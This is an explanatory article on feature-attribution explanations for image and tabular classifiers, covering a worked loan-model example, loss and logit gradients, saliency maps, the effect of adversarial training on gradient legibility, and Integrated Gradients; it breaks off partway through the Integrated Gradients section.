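# Feature-attribution explanations: how they score the influence of each input on a prediction, in image and tabular classification

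## What does a feature-attribution explanation say?

A feature-attribution explanation is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that scores how much each input influenced a single prediction. The inputs, called features, might be the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application, such as income or years in work. Researchers developed the technique because the formula inside a modern model is usually too long for anyone to read. A neural network, for example, may combine thousands of features through millions of learned coefficients. Developers use the scores to look for errors in a model. Lenders also want them because US law requires lenders to tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal.

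Feature-attribution explanations go by many names. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists seven for the image version alone, including sensitivity map, saliency map and feature relevance. Privacy papers use other terms for the same kind of explanation. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, use "feature-based", as does the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *DeepLeak* (2026) uses "attribution-based", and Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, use "attribute based". The last term is easy to misread, because an attribute is a feature, whereas an attribution is the score that a feature receives. A "sensitive attribute" is a fact about a person, such as race or sex.

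### From features to a decision

A classifier is a function that takes the features of one case and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The textbook page *Softmax Regression* uses the example of a greyscale image of two by two pixels, which has four features and shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. Logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for these classes become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so if the classifier chooses the highest-scoring class, it chooses chicken on either scale. A facial-expression classifier works the same way, with classes such as anger and happiness.

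Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. With two classes, there is only one difference, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of one class. For a model that approves or refuses loans, "the logit" means this number.

Training adjusts the coefficients to reduce the average loss, which measures the model's error. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a stated class, normally the true one. If the small image is a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37; if it is a dog, the loss is 2.30. After training, anyone with the model can still compute the loss for any input and any stated class. Many explanation methods start from input-gradients, which are the slopes of the loss or of a logit with respect to each feature.

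Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the definition that much later work repeats. For a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The baseline is the input with which x is compared. Sundararajan and colleagues require a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least tacitly, with a case where the cause is absent. Models have no built-in way to represent an absent pixel or an absent income, so someone has to choose a substitute. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition, while Duddu and Boutet, who work with tables of people, use the average of the inputs.

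Shokri and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for reading these numbers: a high value means the feature had a strong effect, a negative value means it favoured other labels, and a value near zero normally means it was largely irrelevant. The loan example will show an exception to this last reading. The numbers are on the same scale as the output being explained, which may be a logit, a probability or a loss.

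### One applicant, worked in full

Suppose that a lender's model computes

log-odds of approval = 0.5 + 0.8 × income − 1.2 × debt ratio + 0.4 × years employed

on standardised features, where 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above. An applicant arrives with an income of 0.5, a debt ratio of 1.5 and years employed of −1. Her log-odds are 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.8 − 0.4 = −1.3, which is an approval probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.3), about 0.21. The average applicant has log-odds of 0.5 and a probability of about 0.62. If the lender approves at even odds or better, it refuses her and approves the average applicant. The gap to explain is the −1.8 between their log-odds.

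| Feature | Her value | Coefficient | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Debt ratio | 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Years employed | −1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Sum | | | −1.8 |

The constant 0.5 is the same for both applicants, so it cancels out. Each contribution is the coefficient times the input's difference from its average, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). The contributions add up to the whole gap, a property called completeness.

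In the row for years employed, the coefficient is positive because a longer work history would raise her score, and the contribution is negative because her short one lowered it relative to the average. Slopes and contributions can even rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, where the first returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and the second returns 10. The second is the better choice for the next dollar. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

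Apart from that choice between slope and contribution, influence in the loan model is unambiguous because no term contains two features. Moving her debt ratio to the average changes the log-odds by 1.8 whether or not the other features have already moved. Ancona and colleagues prove that five attribution methods give identical answers on a linear model, although they differ on neural networks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that any method that satisfies completeness and two other common conditions must give slope times value on a linear model.

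The agreement depends on the baseline and the scale. If the baseline is an applicant whose debt ratio is also 1.5, debt contributes zero, although the model's coefficient has not changed. The agreement also fails when the scale changes from log-odds to probabilities. Giving the average applicant her income raises the probability from 0.62 to 0.71, or 9 points, while giving her the average income lowers it from 0.21 to 0.15, or 6 points. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that attributions for one credit-risk model differ between probability, log-odds and the yes-or-no decision, and recommends explaining the decision itself when the lender uses the model to accept or reject applicants. For this applicant, that would single out debt, because moving only her debt ratio to the average reverses the refusal, while moving either of the other inputs alone does not. However,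 attributions on the decision scale can jump when an applicant's figures barely change.

### Interactions and flat regions

Another model scores applicants by the smaller of income and collateral, min(x₁, x₂), instead of their sum, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of the other. Both are 0 at the baseline. The applicant has an income of 1 and collateral of 3, so the score rises from 0 to 1. Removing either feature lowers her score by 1, so crediting each feature with the drop its removal causes gives a total of 2 for a change of 1. Adding either feature alone to the baseline changes nothing, so crediting features that way gives a total of 0.

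Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare two methods whose scores do add up correctly. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, gives the whole point to x₁, the scarce quantity. A method based on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features, gives half a point to each. They concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective", and since the function itself is not in dispute, it is hard to see what further fact about the model would settle the choice. One number per feature cannot record that two features matter jointly, and Ancona and colleagues give the same reason why the methods they compare disagree on non-linear models.

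Slope-based explanations have a separate problem where the score is flat. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as income rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For an applicant with an income of 2, the slope is zero, so the explanation gives income a zero, even though her score is one point higher than it would be with no income. The zero correctly indicates that a little more income would not change her score, but it would be wrong to conclude that income played no part in the approval.

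### Pixels and columns

In images, features normally interact. The pixel at a given position may fall on an eyebrow in one photograph and on hair in the next, and its brightness alone carries almost no information about a person's expression. A lowered brow is a pattern across many neighbouring pixels. Images also have many features, with 10,000 in an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how much the output changed. The resulting map depended on the size of the squares and concentrated on the main subject only when they were large. They then took an image of a handwritten digit and deleted pixels in order of attribution. At first, the output changed more when they used a ranking made by blanking one pixel at a time, but after about 20 deletions it had changed more with the ranking from Integrated Gradients. They suggest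 that pixels in the middle of the image may each have little effect alone but a considerable effect together.

People therefore seldom read pixel scores as numbers. They look at a saliency map, a picture that colours each pixel by its attribution, and do the grouping by eye: the bright patch covers the mouth, say. Some maps show support for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. Others plot only the size of the slope, which hides evidence against the class altogether. (Some expression classifiers take the coordinates of facial landmarks instead of pixels, and those features behave much more like the columns of a table.)

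A column has a name and a unit, so an applicant who reads that her debt ratio lowered her score by 1.8 can check that ratio in her file. Tables are complicated by correlations between columns, such as age with years employed, or income with debt. To score one column, a method needs a value function, which is a rule that defines the model's output when only some columns are known. A marginal rule fills in the unknown columns with values from applicants in general. A conditional rule uses values from applicants who resemble this one in the known columns. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that the two rules agree when features are uncorrelated and differ when they are correlated. With correlated features, the marginal rule can evaluate the model on combinations that were rare or absent in its training data, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment.

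The conditional rule can give credit to a column that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Under the conditional rule, body mass index still received some of the credit because it correlates with columns the model uses. So when columns are correlated, the contributions in the loan table hold only under the marginal rule. Chen and colleagues favour the marginal rule for a refused applicant, who wants to know about the lender's formula, and the conditional rule for a biologist looking for genes that matter in a disease.

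### One prediction or the whole model

A second applicant has an income of −2 and average values for every other feature. His log-odds are −1.1, so the lender refuses him too, and the entire gap comes from income. Debt ratio has the largest coefficient in the model, but it contributes exactly zero to his refusal because his debt ratio is average. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that a feature has little weight in the model.

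An attribution vector describes one prediction. A whole linear model can be summarised by its coefficients, which *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) treats as a global attribution. For other models, analysts often average the absolute values of the individual scores over many cases. Averaging signed scores would not work in the loan model, where each feature's contributions average to zero over all applicants because the average applicant is the baseline. A ranking of features by average absolute score may help an auditor, but neither applicant could learn from it why the lender refused. The terminology can be confusing because Ancona and colleagues use "local" for slopes and "global" for contributions relative to a baseline, both for a single prediction.

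### Influence on the model and causes in the world

The −1.8 for debt ratio describes the lender's formula and doesn't show whether debt causes people to default. A feature can have a large influence on a good model even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model predicts s from two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to s. Then x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. The two weights are equal in size, although x₂ on its own carries no information about s. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor.

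In lending, x₁ might be last month's pay including a one-off bonus, and x₂ the bonus. If only regular pay is relevant to repayment, a good model subtracts the bonus, and an accurate attribution gives a large bonus a large negative score. That score does not mean that bonuses lead to default. Scoring each feature by its own relation to the outcome would avoid this misreading, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that it would also miss information that exists only in the combination of features.

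The confusion matters most when people use attributions as advice. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that people who try to change an outcome using methods that credit suppressors will systematically find false positives and choose interventions that cannot work. Chen and colleagues tested attributions as advice on a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of their values with the average, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings from the marginal rule than with rankings from the conditional rule.

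That is good evidence about the model's score, but only numbers in a file changed. The features included the applicant's age, which nobody can set to the average in real life. A real change to one feature can also change others. For example, an applicant who pays off a card from savings lowers both her debt ratio and her savings. A better score also doesn't establish that she has become more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. They add that these associations become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and which hold even less often.

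## Why start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input?

You can read the loan model's slopes directly from its formula. A neural network has no single row of coefficients to read, but its training software already has a procedure for computing slopes, which the simplest explanations reuse.

Training software runs an example through the network, computes the loss, and calculates how fast the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, or learned coefficient. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds these slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output backwards, using the slopes for each layer to compute those for the layer before it. In their lecture slides *Propagation-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) adapt this procedure to explanation by keeping the trained weights fixed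 and carrying the backward pass one step further, to the input. This gives the loss-gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to every input feature. Small changes to the features with the steepest slopes would raise or lower the model's error on this example the most.

A single backward pass computes all the slopes at once. Estimating them by changing one pixel at a time and rerunning the network would take 10,000 extra runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

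### The loss-gradient of one applicant

For the linear loan model, the loss-gradient fits on one line. Let z be the log-odds, p the approval probability and y the stated label, 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The loss is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. Because the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), the slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − p) in the first case and p in the second. Both equal p − y. The log-odds change by wᵢ, the coefficient, for each unit of feature xᵢ, so the chain rule gives

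slope of the loss with respect to xᵢ = (p − y)wᵢ.

Training uses almost the same expression. The slope of the loss with respect to the coefficient wᵢ is (p − y)xᵢ, while the slope with respect to the input xᵢ is (p − y)wᵢ.

The refused applicant from the worked example has an approval probability of 0.21, so p − y is −0.79 under the label "approve" and 0.21 under the label "refuse".

| Feature | Coefficient | Loss-gradient, label "approve" | Loss-gradient, label "refuse" |
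|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.8 | −0.63 | +0.17 |
| Debt ratio | −1.2 | +0.94 | −0.26 |
| Years employed | +0.4 | −0.31 | +0.09 |

Debt ratio ranks first and years employed last under both labels. The signs reverse because more debt moves the model away from "approve" and towards "refuse". The values in the "approve" column are also 3.7 times as large, because the model gives that label a low probability and so the loss is large.

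All the slopes share the factor p − y, so in a linear model every applicant gets the same ranking of features. The man whom the lender refused solely because of his low income has a loss-gradient of (0.20, −0.30, 0.10) under the label "refuse". Debt ratio ranks first for him too, although it contributed nothing to his refusal. In a neural network, the slopes themselves vary between inputs, so the ranking can too.

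The ranking also depends on units. The loan features are all measured in standard deviations, so their slopes are comparable. If employment alone were measured in months, its slope would shrink, because one month is a much smaller step than one standard deviation. This is mostly not a problem for pixels, because they share a brightness scale.

### Why the slopes hold only nearby

A gradient predicts what a change to the input will do through the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent:

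loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ₁ × slope₁ + … + δₙ × slopeₙ,

where δᵢ is the change to feature i. Under the label "approve", the applicant's loss is 1.54. If her debt ratio falls by 0.1, the expansion predicts that the loss will fall by 0.094, and the true fall is 0.093. If her debt ratio falls by 1.5, to the average, the prediction is a fall of 1.41, but the true fall is only 1.07. For a fall of 2, the predicted loss is −0.35, which is impossible because cross-entropy is never negative.

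The error arises because the slope changes as her debt falls. Her approval probability rises, p − y moves towards zero, and each further reduction in debt has less effect on the loss. For small steps, the error grows roughly with the square of the step. This model's log-odds are linear in its inputs, so a linear expansion of the log-odds would be exact at any distance, but in a neural network the logits curve as well as the loss.

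Covert and Lee warn that a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a feature. They add that small changes are meaningless for discrete features. For example, the number of dependants in a loan file must be a whole number. Software will still compute a gradient for that column, but it describes how the model behaves between the values that can occur.

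### What happens when the model is confident

The factor p − y shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the stated label approaches one. For example, an applicant with log-odds of 5 has an approval probability of 0.993. Under the label "approve", this applicant's loss-gradient is about (−0.005, 0.008, −0.003), less than a hundredth of the size of the refused applicant's gradient under the same label. The coefficients are the same for both applicants, but this applicant's loss is already close to zero, so there is little left to reduce.

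So the size of a loss-gradient can't be used to compare how much features mattered in the predictions for two people. An image of an obviously happy face may have a fainter map than an ambiguous one only because the network gives "happy" a higher probability. Scaling each map to its own largest value hides the difference in size but also magnifies any noise in the small slopes. The shrinking also depends on the label: in the confident case above, the label "refuse" gives a factor of 0.993, so the slopes are nearly as large as the coefficients.

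### Several classes

With more than two classes, the cross-entropy for a stated class c is minus its logit plus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to every logit. Differentiating the second part gives an average of all the classes' logit-gradients, each weighted by its softmax probability. The loss-gradient for class c is therefore

−(logit-gradient of c − probability-weighted mean of all logit-gradients).

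Suppose a facial-expression classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for happy, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for surprised. Consider one pixel at the mouth and one in the background.

| Class | Probability | Logit slope, mouth pixel | Logit slope, background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Surprised | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted mean | | 1.3 | 3 |

The gradient of the logit for happy is (2, 3), so it ranks the background pixel first. The gradient of the loss is −(2 − 1.3, 3 − 3) = (−0.7, 0), so it gives the background pixel a score of zero. The loss gradient correctly reflects how each pixel affects the predicted probabilities. Brightening the background pixel by 0.1 raises all three logits by 0.3, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Brightening the mouth pixel by 0.1 raises the probability of happy from 0.60 to 0.64.

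The loss-gradient also depends on the stated class. For neutral, it is (1.3, 0), because a brighter mouth pixel makes neutral less likely. For surprised, it is (0.3, 0). The logit for surprised rises with the mouth pixel, but more slowly than the weighted mean, so surprised loses probability to happy.

### What the early papers differentiated

The two papers that made gradient explanations familiar did not use the loss. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues differentiated the class probability. For two classes, their explanation vector is the gradient of the positive class's probability. For more than two, it is the gradient of the probability that the case does not belong to its predicted class, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. They state that their notion of explanation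 is "not related to the prediction error", since it explains the label the classifier chose, whether or not that label is correct.

In their main test, they trained a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs smooth probabilities, to predict whether compounds cause mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by average slope. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists knew to be harmful came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the tenth ranked 81st. Five substructures known to make compounds safer had a mean rank of 138. The vectors also reproduced a known exception. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but chemists had already reported that steroids are immune to this effect, and epoxides had slopes just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them. Counts are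 discrete, so this success tempers Covert and Lee's warning. The slope on a discrete feature can still indicate whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction if the model is smooth between the counts.

Baehrens and colleagues also describe where their vectors fail. If a case sits exactly where the probability of its class peaks, every slope is zero. Second derivatives can then show which feature matters but not whether to raise or lower it, because changing it in either direction reduces the probability. If the probability is flat over a region, the second derivatives are zero too, so neither the slopes nor the second derivatives give a meaningful explanation.

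Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers and differentiated the class score (the logit) with respect to each pixel. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters, and used a Taylor expansion to treat a deep network as linear near one image, with the derivatives as its weights. Their saliency map plots the absolute value of each derivative. For colour images, it keeps the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel.

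These maps located objects fairly well, although the network had not been trained to do so. Simonyan and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million photographs labelled only with what they showed, then used the brightest parts of each map to outline the object. In a 2013 localisation contest, their method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. This is evidence that logit-gradients carry information about where an object is, but weaker evidence that they explain why the network chose one class over another.

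Simonyan and colleagues explained why they preferred the logit in a different part of the paper, where they generated artificial images that maximise a class's score. A search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted the image to depend only on the chosen class. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking. Their reason makes sense for showing what a class looks like, but it is much less convincing for explaining a decision, because a classifier's choice of "happy" over "neutral" depends on both scores.

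Two later reviews, *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), define gradient explanations on either the logits or the softmax probabilities, and neither definition mentions the loss. The gradient of the loss is therefore neither the first nor the usual choice.

The cross-entropy for a class is minus the logarithm of its probability, so for a softmax classifier the vector of Baehrens and colleagues is the loss-gradient for the predicted class multiplied by that class's probability. In the three-expression example, that is 0.6 × (−0.7, 0) = (−0.42, 0). The two vectors always rank the features of one case identically. They differ in size when the model gives the stated class a low probability, because the slope of the probability is then small and the slope of the loss is not. Training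 software also computes the loss-gradient with the least modification, and the loss-gradient depends only on the probabilities, which the classifier uses to choose a class.

Computing the gradient of the loss requires a label. With the true label, the gradient describes the model's error, which is useful to a developer examining a misclassified photograph. A lender explaining a refusal has no true label, because nobody will know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The lender can use the predicted label instead, and the gradient then describes the prediction.

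### Changing the gradient without changing the classifier

The background pixel in the three-expression example is a mild case of a general weakness. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities, losses and loss-gradients unchanged, but changes each logit-gradient by the slope of the added function. For example, adding a function with slopes (−2, 97) changes the logit-gradient for happy from (2, 3) to (0, 100). The mouth pixel now scores zero, even though the classifier's predictions are unchanged.

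The argument applies to a single class's logit, not to the log-odds of a two-class loan model. Those log-odds are already a difference between two logits, so anything added to both cancels out. The same is true of the difference between the logits for happy and neutral. The gradient of that difference shows which pixels favour happy over neutral, which is narrower than what the loss-gradient shows.

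Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why the logit-gradients of ordinary networks look sensible, given that the loss does not constrain the part they share. They treat the exponential of a logit as an unscaled probability density over images of that class, so the logit-gradient points in the direction that would make the image more typical of the class. If this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images, the gradient will pick out recognisable structure. On this view, the map shows what the class looks like according to the network rather than what distinguishes it from other classes.

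Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training four versions of an 18-layer network. The first had ordinary training. The second added a score-matching term that pushed the implicit density towards the real distribution, the third added a term that pushed it away from that distribution, and the fourth added a penalty on the size of the logit-gradient. To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, followed each network's logit-gradient uphill to produce images, and measured how often an independently trained classifier recognised the intended class.

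| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Next, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest slopes to the image's mean value and recorded how well each network still classified the image. A good map should give the smallest slopes to pixels the network doesn't need. The networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst, which fits the hypothesis. But the two best networks may just tolerate damaged images better, so they also used all four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks again did best, better than the ordinary network's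 own gradients.

This second result supports the hypothesis, but it also casts doubt on the deletion test as a measure of faithfulness, because a map computed from a different network explained the ordinary network better than its own map did. Presumably the borrowed map located the object in the photograph better, and the ordinary network depends on the object too. The experiment also leaves the cause uncertain, because the simple gradient penalty produced more recognisable images than the method designed to align the densities. Srinivas and Fleuret call alignment a possible cause and don't claim to know why ordinary training produces it. They advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit-gradients where they can.

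Loss-gradients also have a weakness, which Srinivas and Fleuret describe in an appendix: two models with nearly identical losses can have very different loss-gradients. For example, adding a small, rapid ripple such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10, more than ten times the largest slope in the applicant's table. They also note that when a model is highly confident, the slopes are small and random variation from training can easily outweigh them.

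The ripple is a less damaging objection than the shifted logits. Adding a function to the logits changes the logit-gradient but not the classifier, so the change in the gradient is unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. The ripple does change the model slightly, and the new loss-gradient matches the model's new slopes, but those slopes hold only over steps far too small to be of interest.

### Why adversarial training makes gradients legible

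Plain saliency maps of ordinary networks are noisy, and Nielsen and colleagues report that much of the later research has tried to clean them up. One way to get a clearer map is to change how the network is trained, using adversarial training. Small changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, can make an ordinary network misclassify it. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, usually by taking repeated steps along the loss-gradient, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Networks trained this way are called robust.

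Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for ordinary and robust networks, using handwritten digits and two sets of photographs. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, but the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice, with no processing except scaling and clipping for display. When Tsipras and colleagues altered images much further than in training, those made using the robust networks came to resemble another class, while those made using the ordinary networks only looked noisy.

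Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarial training forces a network to ignore tiny changes to pixels, as people do, so the network has to depend on features closer to those that people use. They illustrate this with a simple mathematical model in which one feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, and a great many weak features are each shifted slightly, on average, towards the label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more than 99 per cent accurate. But an adversary who moves each weak feature back by twice its average shift makes them all point, on average, to the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99 per cent ordinary accuracy gets at most 19 per cent right under this attack, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95 per cent. A linear classifier's loss gradient is proportional to its weights, so the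 accurate classifier's gradient is spread over the weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient has a single large entry.

The Taylor expansion suggests a more direct reason. If an adversary can change each feature by up to ε, the worst combination of changes raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. For the refused applicant under the label "approve", moving every feature by 0.1 in its worst direction adds 0.1 × (0.63 + 0.94 + 0.31), or about 0.19, to the loss. Adversarial training with a small ε therefore acts much like a penalty on that sum, and such penalties tend to push small slopes to zero while leaving large ones in place. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers possible, one that balances accuracy,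 complexity and the average sum of absolute slopes. As ε shrinks, the saliency maps converge to a sparse map, although training with ε at exactly zero gives a noisy one.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found gradients similar to those from adversarial training under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the input. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that networks trained to have gradients that match human perception withstood attacks much better.

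Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, look for a common cause in geometry. Photographs lie on a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrangements. A small change to a photograph can stay on this surface, producing another plausible photograph, or move off it. Srinivas et al. prove that, for very small random noise, a model is insensitive to changes off the surface exactly when its gradients lie along the surface. Robust training discourages sensitivity in all directions, but distinguishing real photographs requires some sensitivity along the surface, so the model retains it there.

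A gradient that lies along the surface of all photographs is not necessarily legible, because changing the background also gives a plausible photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, which carries information about the class, from the distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal alone, and propose that people find a gradient legible when it lies on the signal. In experiments, insensitivity to changes off the surface correlated well with legibility, which they measured by comparing the gradients with those of image-generating models. They also describe a regime in which robustness is excessive.

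Their proposal assumes that people can recognise whatever separates the classes. This assumption can fail, as the example of the weak features shows. Those features carry information about the label, and the most accurate classifier uses them, yet a gradient spread over thousands of them would look like noise. The signal may also lie somewhere unexpected. If every angry face in a collection came from one studio, the backdrop would be part of the signal, and a map that highlighted it would correctly show what separates the classes in that badly chosen collection.

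*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a related effect in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change faster than their input. With a suitable loss, the gradient of such a network points towards the nearest real example of another class. For an image of a happy face, following the gradient might turn the expression neutral, which is easier to interpret than a scatter of sensitive pixels.

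The evidence that robust networks resemble human vision is weaker than their gradient maps suggest. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a work on adversarial robustness, cautions that such claims rest mostly on visualisations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in each model's "perceptual manifold", roughly the region of inputs that the model assigns to a class. The overlap was no better than chance for ordinary models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This is compatible with the legible maps, which show gradients at real photographs, because the manifold also includes inputs that look like nothing in particular. But it makes it risky to infer from a legible map that the network recognises a face the way a person does.

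Legible gradients also have drawbacks. Tsipras and colleagues found that, with enough training data, robust networks classify ordinary images less accurately than standard networks do. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes maps sparser but can make them less stable, and that smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restores much of the stability. Participants in its human study judged the resulting explanations more sufficient and trustworthy, but these judgments don't show whether the maps are accurate. Recognisable gradients can also help an attacker reconstruct training images, according to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026).

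To get a legible map through robust training, a developer has to retrain the network, and the map then explains the retrained network. If the expression classifier already in use had ordinary training, a clear map from its robust replacement is little help in explaining why the original classified a face as angry. The original's own loss gradient may look like noise, but it does show how steeply that network's loss changes with each pixel.

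## How do later gradient methods turn a slope into a share of the prediction?

Several later gradient methods address a failure of plain slopes that appeared in the earlier example of a score that stops rising with income. As a formula, that score is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

At x = 2 the slope is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Researchers call this saturation. It can easily occur in neural networks because many consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) and so have zero slope wherever z is negative.

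Removing one feature at a time doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, if a lender's model required only one of two guarantors for approval, an applicant with both would get a score of zero for each.

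### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model the slope is the coefficient, so the refused applicant's debt ratio contributes −1.2 × 1.5 = −1.8, as in the first table. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this implicitly compares each value with a baseline of zero. Zero represents the average applicant in standardised loan data and usually black in an image.

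Outside linear models, the scores may not add up to the output. For example, f = x₁x₂ has an output of 2 at (1, 2). The slope for each input is the value of the other, so the slopes are 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 2 and 2, which add up to 4. Each input gets credit for the whole product, because the product would be 0 if that input were 0. In the saturated example, gradient times input still gives 0, since 0 × 2 = 0.

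The scores can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU that outputs max(0, x − 10). Gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. The missing −10 belongs to the constant in the formula, which is not an input feature.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the average slope on the way from the baseline to the input. The score of feature i is

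IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral averages the feature's slope along this line, and the factor in front is the feature's change in value from the baseline to the input.

In the saturated example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole rise in the output. For the product, with a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, 2α). The slope for x₁ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₁ changes by 1, so its score is 1. The slope for x₂ is α, which averages ½, and x₂ changes by 2, so its score is also 1. The two scores add up to the output of 2.

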